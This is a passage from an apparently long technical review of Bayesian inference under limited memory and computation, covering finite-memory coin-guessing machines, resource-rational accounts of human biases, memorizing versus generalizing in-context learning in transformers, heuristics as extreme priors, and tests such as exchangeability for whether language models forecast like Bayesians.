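In this problem, the memory limit rules out exact inference, but it raises the error substantially only when the memory is tiny. Thirteen states are enough to bring the error below 1 per cent. With 256 states, or eight bits, the lowest error is about 10⁻⁴⁵.

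The machine also differs from a noisy Bayesian in that its conclusion depends on the order of the flips. After five heads and then five tails, a Bayesian learner is back at even odds. The five-state counter reaches state 5 after two heads, and 95 per cent of the time it is still there after the last tail. That state carries odds of 5 to 1 for a bias of 0.6. If the tails come first, the counter most likely finishes in state 1. The randomness helps only because of where it occurs, since a counter that ignored 99 per cent of the flips in every state would be a slower version of the plain counter, with the same error of 0.275. If there are more than two kinds of observation, the machine moves only on the one that most favours each hypothesis and ignores the others.

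How much randomisation helps depends on the size of the memory. Hellman and Cover (1971), in *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, proved that for any m there are problems on which every deterministic machine with m states does little better than guessing, while a randomised machine with two states is almost always right. But Hellman (1972), in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*, showed that on any given problem a deterministic machine can match a randomised one with a fixed number of extra bits of memory. For the coin, one extra bit is roughly enough when the memory is large. Berg and colleagues describe a deterministic machine that waits for a long run of heads or of tails, and by their formula it needs about twice as many states as the randomised counter for the same error. Its rule is about as short as the counter's but works quite differently.

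The best machine arranges its states in a line and moves one step at a time, even though the problem limits only the number of states and allows any table of moves between them. With five states and two outcomes, there are almost ten million possible tables even without randomness, and the best one could have been irregular. *Estimating a Probability Using Finite Memory* has a similar result for a learner that estimates a coin's bias instead of choosing between two values. It shows that for every randomised machine there is another with the same number of states that moves only between neighbours on a line and whose mean squared error is no larger, whatever the bias.

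The simple machine is also robust to changes in the coin's bias. Managoli and Prabhakaran let an adversary, who can see the machine's state, choose a new bias before every flip. If the bias must be at least 0.6 under one hypothesis and at most 0.4 under the other, their theorem implies that the five-state counter can still get arbitrarily close to an error of 0.165.

### Biases that a small memory makes worthwhile

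Wilson (2003), in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, used the same kind of machine to explain some well-known errors of human judgement. An agent receives a series of "high" or "low" signals, each of which points to the true state of the world with a fixed reliability. After each signal there is a small, constant chance that the agent must stop and decide. If the agent has at least three memory states and expects a long series, its best rule is the sticky counter. The longer the expected series, the more rarely the agent should leave its end states. It should still leave them many times before a typical series ends, because a state it never leaves carries weaker evidence.

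Over a short series of signals, an agent with this rule looks biased. If it has three states and starts in the middle one, a single signal moves it to one end, where it ignores nearly all signals that point the other way. A psychologist would call this confirmation bias, or giving too much weight to first impressions.

Two agents' beliefs can even move further apart on the same evidence. In Wilson's example, both agents have four memory states, but one starts in state 2 and the other in state 3. If the signals are 60 per cent reliable, these states correspond to probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 that the world is in its "high" state. Both agents receive a low signal and then two high ones, so the evidence favours "high" overall. The first agent still becomes more convinced of "low", because it drops to state 1, at a probability of 0.23, and almost certainly stays there. The second drops to state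 2 and then climbs to state 4, at 0.77. Exact Bayesian learners with the same starting beliefs would finish at 0.50 and 0.69.

Wilson compares this with a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read the same studies of its effects and each group became more certain of its original view. The comparison shows that polarisation can come from a good rule for a small memory, but it is not evidence that the readers' memories were that small. Other explanations are possible, such as readers finding more fault with studies they disagree with.

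Over a long series of signals, the agent starts to overweight the latest signals instead of the earliest. Its beliefs also become too cautious, because even its most confident state represents only a few signals' worth of evidence. The journal version, *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (2014), adds salience to the effects that the best rule can explain.

Chatterjee and Hu (2021) studied agents with limited memory that also choose when to stop collecting evidence. In some environments these agents can still carry out the optimal Bayesian analysis. In others, satisfactory rules ignore some of the information and ignore small differences between environments. So if a learner's behaviour stays the same when the task changes slightly, the learner may be taking a sensible shortcut rather than failing to notice the change.

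### Whether learning finds the best procedure

Hellman and Cover's theorem identifies the lowest error but doesn't show how a learner would arrive at a machine that achieves it. Binz and colleagues note that no known theorem guarantees that training will succeed in meta-learning, and the same caveat applies here. In the coin problem, a learner that already has the plain counter could improve it by small steps, because the error falls steadily as the end states become harder to leave. A learner that starts from some other table of moves may not be able to improve this way. Wilson proved that an agent with the best rule can never gain by departing from it at a single point. The rule is therefore stable once the agent has it, but this doesn't show that it is easy to find.

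Searching for the best procedure can also take more computation than solving the original problem. Russell and Subramanian mention a computer with eight megabytes of program memory, which could hold any of 2^(2²⁶) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. In 1971, the statistician I. J. Good proposed that a rational agent should account for the time and effort of deliberation in every decision. Russell and Subramanian reply that choosing the best way to deliberate is often harder than the original decision. A learner that lacks the time for exact inference presumably also lacks the time to find the ideal substitute.

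The usual answer is that the learner does not have to search for an algorithm at the moment of decision. Lieder and Griffiths propose that evolution, childhood development and experience have already done most of the searching, so the effort is spread over many decisions. Russell and Subramanian likewise have a designer do the search once. They also define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, modelled on how complexity theorists ignore constant factors when comparing algorithms.

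This answer addresses the resources the search requires, but not whether the search succeeds. Lieder and Griffiths say that the processes of adaptation are also limited, so we should not expect people's heuristics to be perfectly resource-rational. This weakens the argument, which infers what the learner does from what would be best, because a merely good procedure can have a completely different structure from the best one. With one extra bit of memory, the machine that waits for long runs is about as accurate as the sticky counter, so a researcher who knew only the memory size and the error rate could easily guess the wrong machine.

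Some evidence suggests that training can come close to optimal strategies for thinking. Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, note that finding these strategies takes so much computation that one founder of the field gave up on it. They trained a recurrent network to choose between two or three snacks. At each step, the network could either make its choice or inspect one snack, which gave it a noisy reading of the snack's value. Each inspection carried a penalty, and switching to a different snack added another. Training maximised the total reward minus these penalties.

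The trained network showed the main features of the optimal policy. It tended to inspect the snacks it had examined least, and with three snacks it soon stopped looking at the worst one. This gives some support to the premise that training finds what performs best, though the task is small enough for researchers to compute the optimum. The study gives less support to the idea that a limited learner abandons Bayesian updating. The network was selective about what it inspected, but it apparently kept track of the results much as a Bayesian would, since Chen and colleagues could read the exact posterior mean and precision for each snack almost perfectly from its internal state.

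### Noise and patchwork

In some cases, the best computation that a limited learner can carry out is Bayesian inference plus noise. Suppose a learner can draw samples from its posterior predictive distribution but cannot calculate the probabilities, and it must guess the next flip of a coin that, given the evidence, has a two-thirds chance of landing heads. Always guessing heads would be right 66.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.6 per cent for guessing whatever a single sample shows and 58.0 per cent for taking the majority of three samples. If samples are slow, one may be the best number to draw. Lieder and Griffiths cite work by Vul and colleagues, who calculated how many such mental simulations a limited agent should run. An agent of this kind chooses each option about as often as that option is likely to be right, so "Bayes plus sampling noise" describes it well.

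In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*, Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023) found that the algorithm an agent follows can depend on how severe its limit is. Their agent chooses among three options whose average rewards it believes to be about −1, 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 1 for each belief. It maximises expected reward minus a penalty, which is a fixed weight times the amount of information its choice uses from its beliefs. When the weight is low, the agent follows Thompson sampling, drawing one possible set of average rewards from the posterior and taking the best option in that draw. As the weight rises, the agent shifts to always taking the option with the highest expected reward. At very high weights, it chooses at random.

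Only the intermediate behaviour resembles a heuristic, "take the option with the best average". Random behaviour at the lowest capacities is expected, since a learner with almost no capacity can only guess. Hellman and Cover's formula likewise gives an error of one half for a machine with a single state. But Arumugam and colleagues assume throughout that the agent's posterior is exact, and count only its use against the agent's limited capacity. Their example therefore concerns how a limited agent acts on its beliefs, and doesn't address what happens when forming those beliefs is the part that demands the most resources.

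A limited learner might instead use a patchwork of different rules for different inputs, with a long list of exceptions. Lieder and Griffiths argue that a separate heuristic for every situation would take too many resources, not least because the learner would have to choose among them. Whether this is right depends on which resource is scarce. If it is storage, a single compact rule has the advantage. If it is time, a large table of stored answers may still be better. Russell and Subramanian, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a university department choosing its PhD students, conclude that the best procedure "may be neither elegant nor illuminating", although in the case of the sticky counter it is both.

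### Costs chosen to fit the behaviour

Calling a learner resource-rational rules out no behaviour unless the computational costs are set independently of the behaviour being explained. Otherwise, a theorist can make any rule, however poor, maximise expected utility minus computational cost by assigning it no cost and every alternative an enormous one. Hodgson (2012), in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*, makes the same objection to economics, arguing that because nobody can observe utility, theorists can fit utility maximisation to any behaviour, even that of non-human organisms. Lieder and Griffiths' method could invite this problem because, when a model's predictions fail, the researcher may revise the assumed mental architecture and its costs, and then derive a new model.

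A small change in what counts towards a resource limit can produce a very different optimum, even when the researcher is not trying to fit the data. Hellman and Cover's learner has no clock. If it had one whose memory did not count towards the limit, three states would be enough to make its error arbitrarily small. Thomas Cover had already found a four-state method that uses such a clock. One bit stores the current guess, and the other records whether the current run of identical flips is still unbroken. The clock divides the flips into blocks that alternately test for an unbroken run of heads and an unbroken run of tails. The required runs get longer at a carefully chosen rate, so that eventually only the correct guess keeps passing its test. Berg and colleagues exclude such machines from their comparison because a clock is itself a form of memory. That decision is reasonable, but it affects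 both the best procedure and its error.

One way to meet the objection is to fix the costs in advance. In some perception experiments, people earn points for each correct judgement and work at their own pace, so the rules of the task determine how much evidence they should collect to earn the most points per second. Lieder and Griffiths report that Bogacz and colleagues derived this amount, and that Holmes and Cohen found people collect more than that before deciding. The prediction was wrong, but a theory with freely chosen costs could not have been tested this way.

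A researcher can also try to explain a wide range of behaviour with a single adjustable penalty. Binz and Endres (2019), in *Where Do Heuristics Come From?*, trained recurrent networks to gamble under a penalty on the description length of their weights, and compared them with 44 people. Different penalty strengths fit different people, and nobody had measured those strengths independently. Still, they tried only six strengths, which cannot reproduce every conceivable behaviour, and the networks failed to match some groups of participants. Binz and Endres suggest comparing the penalty strength that fits each person with how long that person takes to decide, which would tie the penalty to something measurable.

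With artificial networks, researchers know the number of units, layers and digits of precision exactly, so they have less room to invent resource limits. But they may still not know which limit causes the network's behavior, as with Gagnon and colleagues' transformers. A better test is to change one limit at a time and check whether performance changes as the theory predicts. In the coin problem, each additional memory state should multiply the odds of a correct guess by 1.5 for a learner close to the bound.

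## Bayes-optimal relative to which prior

Whether a forecast is Bayes-optimal depends on the prior. For the coin that landed heads seven times in ten flips, adding half a head and half a tail to the counts gives 0.682 instead of Laplace's 0.667. That forecast is slightly wrong if the coins' biases are uniformly distributed, but exact under a Beta(½, ½) prior, which gives more weight to strongly biased coins.

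Changing the loss can also turn an error into the right answer. Suppose the learner must estimate the coin's bias and loses a point whenever it is off by more than a tiny margin. Under the uniform prior, the best answer is then the peak of the posterior, 0.7, which is also the raw frequency. Changing the likelihood can do the same. A delta rule moves the current estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new observation, so it never settles on a coin's fixed bias. But if a quantity drifts in random steps and the learner measures it with Gaussian noise, a delta rule with the right fraction becomes the exact Bayesian update after enough observations.

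Calling a learner "not Bayesian" is therefore meaningful only relative to a specified prior, likelihood and loss. If any prior is allowed, the claim is false for every learner that gives proper probabilities. Multiplying such a learner's successive forecasts gives a probability for every possible sequence, and a Bayesian who was certain that sequences follow exactly this distribution would make the same forecasts. The claim can be true of such a learner only if the set of hypotheses is restricted. For example, the five-state counter's conclusion depends on the order of the flips, which no prior over coins with a fixed bias can reproduce.

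### Regression from a fixed list of tasks

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns transformers that learn linear regression in context. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) defined a task as a list of eight numbers, w. Each input x is also a list of eight numbers, and the output is y = w·x plus some noise. They drew a fixed set of M tasks from a bell-curve distribution. For each training sequence, they picked one of these tasks at random and used it to generate 16 new input-output pairs. They trained the network to predict each output from its input and the earlier pairs, minimising the squared error.

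A Bayesian can bring two different priors to this problem. The memorizing predictor considers only the M tasks on the list. It estimates w as an average of them, weighted by how well each one fits the pairs so far:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, where pᵢ is proportional to exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, and the weights pᵢ add up to 1. The generalizing predictor instead uses the whole bell-curve distribution that the tasks came from. Its estimate is

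ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

where X is the table of inputs so far, y is the list of outputs and I is the identity matrix. Statisticians call this ridge regression. It fits the data by least squares while pulling the estimate towards zero.

Suppose each task has one number, w, instead of eight, and the list contains only w = 1 and w = −1. The noise variance is 0.25, and the first pair is x = 1, y = 0.5. The memorizing predictor gives odds of about 55 to 1 in favour of w = 1 and estimates 0.96, while ridge regression estimates 0.4. If the pairs come from a new task with w = 0.5, then as more arrive, the ridge estimate will approach 0.5, but the memorizing predictor will put nearly all its probability on w = 1.

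Ridge regression is also a much smaller algorithm. For a list of 32,768 tasks, the memorizing predictor has to store 262,144 numbers, while ridge regression can work from 44 running totals (the distinct entries of XᵀX and Xᵀy). So a limited learner could become simpler by doing exact inference under a different prior.

The memorizing predictor has the lowest possible loss on tasks from the list, so training favors it. Raventós and colleagues found that networks trained on up to about 64 tasks matched it and performed poorly on new tasks. Networks trained on longer lists behaved more like ridge regression. The researchers then gave the networks more sequences per task, which should have helped them learn the list. For lists of 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, the extra training moved the networks away from ridge regression. But beyond a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, it moved them closer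 to ridge regression, even on the training tasks, where ridge regression has a higher loss than the memorizing predictor.

This is why Raventós and colleagues call the result non-Bayesian, meaning that the network departs from the Bayesian predictor whose prior is the training distribution. To check whether the network was using this prior but had stored the tasks imprecisely, they compared it with a predictor that blurs each task on the list into a small bell curve, with the width that worked best on new tasks. At intermediate list lengths, the network still did better on new tasks than this blurred predictor.

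Wakayama and Suzuki, whose title calls in-context learning "provably Bayesian", compare a network with the Bayesian predictor for the distribution that generates its tasks. The two titles are compatible because a network above the threshold is close to the Bayesian predictor for the wide distribution and further from the one for the list.

### Trading loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, treat both predictors as Bayesian and ask why a network would behave like one rather than the other. They trained transformers on lists of 4 to 4,096 tasks in three settings: linear regression, drawing balls from urns, and classification. In the urn setting, the network saw coloured balls from one of D urns and had to predict the next colour. The memorizing predictor infers which training urn the balls came from. The generalizing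 predictor adds one to the count of each colour, which extends Laplace's formula to more than two outcomes. In the classification setting, the network saw a sequence of noisy items with labels, then had to label another noisy copy of one of them. The memorizing predictor identifies the item from training and ignores the rest of the sequence, while the generalizing predictor copies the labels of the most similar items in the sequence.

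Their theory applies Bayes' rule to the predictors themselves. It treats the network's forecast as an average of the two predictors' forecasts, with a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−η)) on the memorizing one. The quantity η is the log-odds in its favour:

η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − (K_M^β − K_G^β) ln 2

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average loss on the training tasks is than the generalizing predictor's. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorizing and generalizing predictors, in bits. The first term is evidence from training. It grows more slowly than N because networks learn less from each new batch than an ideal learner would. The second term is a prior that favours simple predictors. Each additional bit of K^β halves a predictor's prior probability.

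At the start of training, the prior dominates and the network generalizes. If the memorizing predictor has the lower loss, the evidence eventually outweighs the prior and the network switches to it. A longer list makes the memorizing predictor more complex and reduces its advantage in loss, so the switch comes later. If α is 0.5, for example, doubling the complexity term quadruples the number of steps before the switch. In the urn setting, the time before the switch did grow faster than the number of urns, although the last two switches came later than predicted.

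For each of 72 sets of training runs, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted α, β and γ to the network's forecasts on 80 per cent of the combinations of list length and training time, and kept the rest for testing. Comparing the theory's forecasts with the network's gave a mean R² of 0.97 for regression, a mean rank correlation of 0.97 for urns and a mean agreement of 0.92 for classification. The regression result is less impressive than it sounds, because both predictors do well on regression data, so even a wrong mixture of them would probably resemble the network's output. A more demanding test compares the theory's weight on the memorizing predictor with the network's measured position between the two predictors. These correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 in all three settings.

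Wurgaft and colleagues also varied the width of the layers that process each position separately. Wider networks memorized more, and the fitted β fell exponentially with width, which suggests that larger networks penalize complexity less. Similarly, Raventós and colleagues had found that adding layers to a small transformer or widening its embeddings raised the number of tasks it needed before it generalized. These results fit the idea that tight limits favour simple algorithms. But Wurgaft and colleagues estimated β separately for each width, so their equation describes the effect of width but does not predict it.

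They dispute that there is a permanent threshold. In regression with 256 or 512 tasks, their networks were still getting closer to ridge regression at the end of training, but they were approaching the memorizing predictor faster. They argue that these networks would probably switch as well with enough training.

### Could the Bayesian account fail?

Wurgaft and colleagues respond that whether generalizing is non-Bayesian depends on the assumed prior. Ridge regression is optimal for the wide distribution of tasks. A learner whose prior favors simple predictors can be right to use ridge regression even on the training tasks, until the evidence for a more complex predictor is strong enough.

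If a theorist could choose new prior odds for each list length and training time, this reply could not fail, because any mixture of the two predictors corresponds to some odds. An earlier method did roughly that and would have needed more than 900 parameters for many of the sets of runs. Wurgaft and colleagues use three parameters, and their equation makes definite predictions about conditions it was not fitted to, so it can be wrong.

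The networks departed from Bayes-optimality in one respect. The equation implies that the weight on the memorizing predictor should eventually reach 1 whenever that predictor has the lower loss, but with a constant learning rate, the weight levelled off below 1. Lowering the learning rate during training sometimes removed the discrepancy, but the result was fragile. In regression, it worked when the learning rate took 500 steps to reach its peak and failed when it took 5,000. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions do not cover this departure.

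The complexity measure is a weaker point. K is the length of the shortest program that computes the predictor, which no algorithm can determine in general. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore took the Python code for each predictor, together with any table of numbers it needs, compressed it with four standard programs, and used the smallest result. They did not count the PyTorch library that the code calls. A matrix inverse therefore adds only the few characters needed to call it to the measured length, whereas a transformer has to build one out of multiplications and additions. They mention this limitation.

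The compressed size of the memorizing predictor is mostly the size of its table. The table contains random numbers, which hardly compress, so for long lists K_M is roughly proportional to the number of tasks. A table of 1,000 urns with eight colours, stored as 32-bit numbers, takes about 256,000 bits. Taken literally, that implies prior odds of 2²⁵⁶⁰⁰⁰ to 1 against memorizing. Without β, the theory penalized complexity far too heavily. A β of 0.5 would reduce the exponent to about 500. The good fit therefore supports the claim that the complexity penalty grows with the number of tasks a network stores, at a rate estimated from the network's behaviour. It provides little evidence about whether ridge regression itself is simple for a transformer.

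When the lists are short, the size of the code matters more than the size of the table, and the measure failed there in three classification conditions. Networks trained on few tasks memorized them, although the compressed files for the two predictors were about the same size. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five in those conditions only, and the theory then fitted well. The adjustment may reflect a real difficulty in copying labels, but they chose it to match the behaviour it was supposed to explain.

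A theorist can also protect the Bayesian account by reclassifying its failures. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), which builds on Wakayama and Suzuki's theory, assumes that the order of the examples carries no information. When an example's position biases a real network, the paper calls this an "algorithmic deviation" from the ideal and keeps the assumption. That is a reasonable way to define an ideal, but it means order effects can't count as evidence against the Bayesian account.

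### Uncertainty about the list itself

A preference for simplicity is not the only prior that makes a learner generalize first and memorize later. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, study the urn problem with a Bayesian learner that knows how many urns there are but has to infer their contents from the training data. Before it has any data, every urn could contain anything, so its forecasts follow the add-one rule. Once it knows the urns, it forecasts like the memorizing predictor. At no point does it compare the complexity of the two. With D urns and C colours, its average excess loss over the memorizing predictor is, to a good approximation when data are plentiful,

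D(C − 1) / (2 × number of balls seen in training)

The numerator counts the unknown probabilities, since each urn has C − 1 that are free to vary. One-layer transformers needed data on the same scale to learn the urns, and their excess loss shrank in the same inverse proportion to the amount of data, with no fitted parameters. A transformer also has to learn the add-one rule, which this ideal learner has from the start. The amount of data needed to learn this generalizing rule did not depend on the number of urns, so with many urns the transformers learned the rule first. Cagnetta and Christensen consider "memorizing" a misleading label, because the predictor stores the urns and not the training sequences.

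This explanation probably does not extend to Raventós and colleagues' regression networks. A list of 32,768 tasks has 262,144 unknown numbers, and the networks were trained on about two billion input-output pairs, nearly 8,000 per unknown. If the same kind of count applies to regression, an exact Bayesian learner would have learned the list long before training ended. The networks still behaved like ridge regression, so the cause must lie in the network or its training. Cagnetta and Christensen likewise expect generalization to last only if something constrains the network's parameters or its training budget.

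### Four algorithms for Markov chains

In the urn and regression problems, the two predictors differ only in their priors. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, examine a task in which predictors can also differ in what they read from the sequence. A Markov chain moves between states, here ten of them, and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. The researchers trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of chains and compared the forecasts with four predictors:

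| | Uses how often each state occurs | Uses which state follows which |
|---|---|---|
| **Generalizes to new chains** | Forecasts the overall frequencies | Forecasts what has followed the current state so far |
| **Memorizes the training chains** | Identifies the chain from its frequencies, then uses its stored transition table | Identifies the chain from its transitions, then uses its stored transition table |

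Every network began by predicting the overall frequencies. With fewer than about 94 chains, it then moved to the memorizing algorithms, first the one that uses frequencies, then gradually the one that uses transitions. With more chains, it switched abruptly to generalizing from transitions. It later memorized the chains anyway, unless there were more than roughly 7,000. Gibson and colleagues extrapolated that figure from how the delay before memorization grew.

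The predictor that identifies a chain by its frequencies does not match exact Bayesian inference over the chains under any prior. Take two chains with two states, A and B. One switches state with probability 0.9 at each step and the other with probability 0.1. Both spend half their time in each state in the long run, so the predictor cannot distinguish them by frequency, and it gives a 0.5 chance of a switch after either ABABABAB or AAAABBBB. An exact Bayesian would count seven switches in the first sequence and one in the second. Its odds for the switching chain would be 9¹² times higher after the first sequence than after the second, so no prior odds make both forecasts 0.5. However, if the hypotheses also include a fair coin, a Bayesian who is certain of it will give 0.5 every time.

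Gibson and colleagues also found separate circuits for the algorithms. To generalize from transitions, the network finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what came next. To memorize, it averages information about pairs of neighbouring states into a single vector that identifies the chain. When they replaced this vector with one from another chain's sequence, the network's forecasts followed the other chain's transition table, which shows that the network uses the vector to make its forecasts.

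They then tested what sets the threshold of 94 chains. They slowed the training of the generalizing circuit by shrinking some of its gradients, without changing what the network could compute, and the threshold roughly doubled. This change does not affect compressed program length, so a prior based on that length does not predict the shift. Wurgaft and colleagues could account for the shift by refitting their parameters, or by letting "prior" cover everything about training that favours one predictor over another, but the second option would leave the term with almost no meaning.

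Gibson and colleagues attribute the threshold to competition between circuits during training. The circuit that forecasts better early on gains more influence over the output, and so receives a larger share of further training. Near 94 chains, the outcome depended on the random seed. Some networks developed the generalizing circuit early, while others still had not developed it after 50,000 steps. This weakens the premise that training selects whatever performs best within a learner's limits. The upper threshold, however, does seem to reflect such a limit. In a simplified model of the memorizing circuit, removing one layer from the part that turns the vector into a forecast lowered the corresponding threshold by a factor of about ten.

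### Heuristics as extreme priors

Psychologists face the same question about people. Suppose someone has to predict which of two football teams will win, using cues such as league position and recent goals. One rule, tallying, picks the team that leads on more cues. Another, take-the-best, goes through the cues from most to least reliable and decides on the first one that separates the teams. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) derived both rules from Bayesian regression in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*.

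The derivation of tallying assumes that the learner knows which team each cue favours but not how strongly. The prior for each cue's weight is half of a bell curve, so the weight cannot have the wrong sign. As the curve narrows, all the weights shrink towards zero, but their ratios approach 1. Only the ratios affect the choice, so in the limit every cue counts equally. The data have no influence in that limit, so the learner counts as Bayesian only because a completely fixed opinion is a valid prior.

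Take-the-best needs a different prior, which suppresses what the learner knows about correlations between cues. In the limit, each cue gets the weight it would have if it were the only one. A cue that is right in three of every four cases where it separates the teams gets a weight of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Parpart and colleagues then add a rule that follows the single cue with the strongest weighted vote, which produces take-the-best. A rule that counts the votes instead produces tallying from the same prior and posterior, so the prior accounts for only part of take-the-best.

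Parpart and colleagues tested priors of different strengths on 20 data sets that earlier researchers had used to show that heuristics can beat regression. A prior of intermediate strength did best on all 20, and they conclude that ignoring information is rarely, if ever, the best policy. Their comparison doesn't account for how much computation each method needs, so a learner short of time might still do better with a heuristic. They also identified the best strength from performance on the test cases, whereas a real learner would have to find it from its own experience. They leave open whether people use the heuristics or something closer to the intermediate models.

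Another way to connect heuristics with Bayesian inference is to keep the same prior but summarise the data. *The ABC of heuristics* (2026) models how people inferred causal connections from the timing of events. Its model does approximate Bayesian inference from simple counts of events instead of the full record, and it matched people's judgements at least as well as full Bayesian models and earlier heuristics did. As with the Markov chains, the information a learner uses from the data can matter as much as its prior.

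Attributing a learner's behaviour to an odd prior implies that one prior, over stated hypotheses and with a stated likelihood and loss, accounts for all its forecasts. A researcher can estimate that prior from some of the forecasts and test it on others, including forecasts made after more data or after the same data in a different order. If no single prior fits, the learner is using a different algorithm. For example, someone who tallies cues after ten matches but weights them unequally after a thousand cannot have an infinitely strong prior on equal weights, though a strong finite one might fit.

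If one prior does fit every choice, we can't tell from the choices alone which calculation produced them, so we need evidence about the process. Someone using take-the-best can stop at the first cue that separates the teams, while someone using the Bayesian version weighs every cue before picking the strongest.

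## How departures from Bayesian inference are detected

A good way to judge a test for Bayesian inference is to try it on a learner whose algorithm we already know. Take a delta rule that forecasts coin flips. It starts at 0.5 and, after every flip, moves its forecast 30 per cent of the way towards 1 for heads or 0 for tails:

new forecast = old forecast + 0.3 × (flip − old forecast)

Bruckner, Heekeren and Nassar (2025) point out in *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* that such rules need little memory or computation, because the learner stores one number and makes one small correction per observation. After three heads, the forecast probability of heads is 0.829, and three tails then lower it to 0.284. If the tails come first, the final forecast is 0.716. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the coin's bias forecasts 0.5 after either sequence, because both contain three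 heads in six flips.

Laplace's formula is also a kind of delta rule, but its learning rate shrinks with each flip. The first flip moves its forecast a third of the way towards the outcome, and the seventh only a ninth. A constant rate of 0.3 is therefore nearly right at the start and much too high later. Over many uniformly drawn coins, the delta rule's mean squared error in estimating the bias settles at 0.029, while the Bayesian's error shrinks towards zero.

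### Distance from the exact forecast

The most direct test is to compute the exact posterior predictive and measure how far the learner's forecast diverges from it. For the delta rule after HHHTTT, the divergence is 0.103 nats, about forty times the divergence for the raw frequency after seven heads in ten flips.

This test works only on problems that the researcher can solve exactly. If the divergence were zero on every input, the learner's outputs would be Bayesian for the chosen prior. A small average divergence is much weaker evidence, because a simpler rule may match the learner's outputs just as closely. The researcher should therefore also measure how far those outputs are from the predictions of other plausible rules.

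*LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) tested two Qwen2.5 language models, which have 7 and 14 billion weights, by comparing their forecasts with Bayesian ones. Short sequences are more useful for this test, because the Bayesian forecast and the raw frequency are almost identical after a long sequence. After four symbols, the smaller model was 0.134 bits closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the raw frequency, and with four possible symbols instead of two it was 0.76 bits closer. After 256 random zeros and ones, the two models' forecasts were 0.020 and 0.011 bits from the Bayesian ones, but a model that forecast the raw frequency would also be close to them by then.

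Most of that advantage probably comes from symbols that have not yet appeared, because the raw frequency gives them zero probability. Chlon and colleagues' Bayesian reference adds half a count to each symbol. They compared it with the add-one rule, and neither was consistently closer to the models. The results are therefore evidence that the models leave some probability for unseen symbols, but they do not identify a particular prior.

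Their regression test is more informative because the Bayesian forecast and the usual point estimate have the same centre there and differ only in spread. Given four example pairs, the smaller model was closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the point estimate in 95 per cent of cases, by 0.65 bits on average. It was still 0.77 bits away from the Bayesian forecast, so calling it Bayesian would be inaccurate.

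### Changing the order of the evidence

Some tests can detect a departure from Bayesian inference without comparing against the exact Bayesian answer. If a coin has a fixed bias, the order of the flips carries no information about the bias, so a Bayesian learner gives every reordering of a sequence the same probability, a property called exchangeability. The delta rule lacks this property, since it gives THH a probability of 0.095 and HHT only 0.080.

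Around 1930 Bruno de Finetti proved a converse, that if a learner's forecasts are exchangeable for sequences of every length, they are the forecasts of a Bayesian with some prior over coins of fixed bias. Passing the test in full would therefore show that the outputs are Bayesian, even if nobody knew the prior. In practice, researchers can try only some of the orders, so they can find failures but cannot rule them out.

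Sensitivity to order counts against a learner only if the order really is irrelevant. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is either 0.8 or 0.2, with a 10 per cent chance of switching between them after each flip. An exact Bayesian who knows this gives the next flip a 0.309 probability of heads after HHHTTT and 0.691 after TTTHHH. This order effect is almost the same as the delta rule's, but it is correct here because recent flips are better evidence of the coin's present state. Bruckner and colleagues similarly argue that people who expect frequent change should have high learning rates, and that some apparent biases may be sound inference from a mistaken belief about how often things change.

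Language models often change their forecasts when someone reorders the examples in a prompt. Chlon and colleagues accept that this rules out exact Bayesian inference on unordered data, but argue that the size of the effect matters more than its existence. If the Bayesian forecast is the same for every order, then

average excess loss over orders = excess loss of the averaged forecast + cost of using a single order

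The delta rule's forecasts for the two orders HHHTTT and TTTHHH average exactly 0.5, so the first term is zero and the whole 0.103 nats comes from using a single order. A learner can be "Bayesian in expectation" in this sense.

For transformers that Chlon and colleagues trained on coin flips, both terms were small. Over 200 flips, the excess loss averaged about 0.002 bits per flip across orders, and was between 0.005 and 0.010 for the worst order they sampled. In pretrained models, the effect of order on loss depended on the task. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, averaging a Qwen model's forecasts over 16 orders of the examples lowered its loss by only 0.0023 nats. When the model answered questions from a set of unordered passages, averaging over orders lowered its loss by 0.104 nats per token. The reduction for a Llama model was a tenth of that.

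The order effects seem to come largely from positional encoding, which marks each symbol's position in a transformer's input sequence. Chlon and colleagues restarted the position numbers at the beginning of each example, which cut the variance between orders by a factor of 21 but slightly raised the loss. In a control task where the first example had a special meaning, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66. They also trained small transformers with different encodings, and the one with no positional encoding had no order effect.

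They conclude from this that exchangeability fails because of the positional encoding, not the architecture. The experiment doesn't quite support that, because their small transformers pooled information from all positions before making a forecast. Without a positional encoding, such a network cannot respond to order, whatever it learns. In an ordinary language model, each position receives information only from earlier ones, which can make order matter even without a positional encoding.

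### The martingale property

Suppose a learner draws the next flip from its own forecast, adds it to the record as if it were real, and forecasts again. The invented flip contains no information about the coin, so it may push the forecast up or down but should not change it on average. This is called the martingale property, and every exchangeable learner has it.

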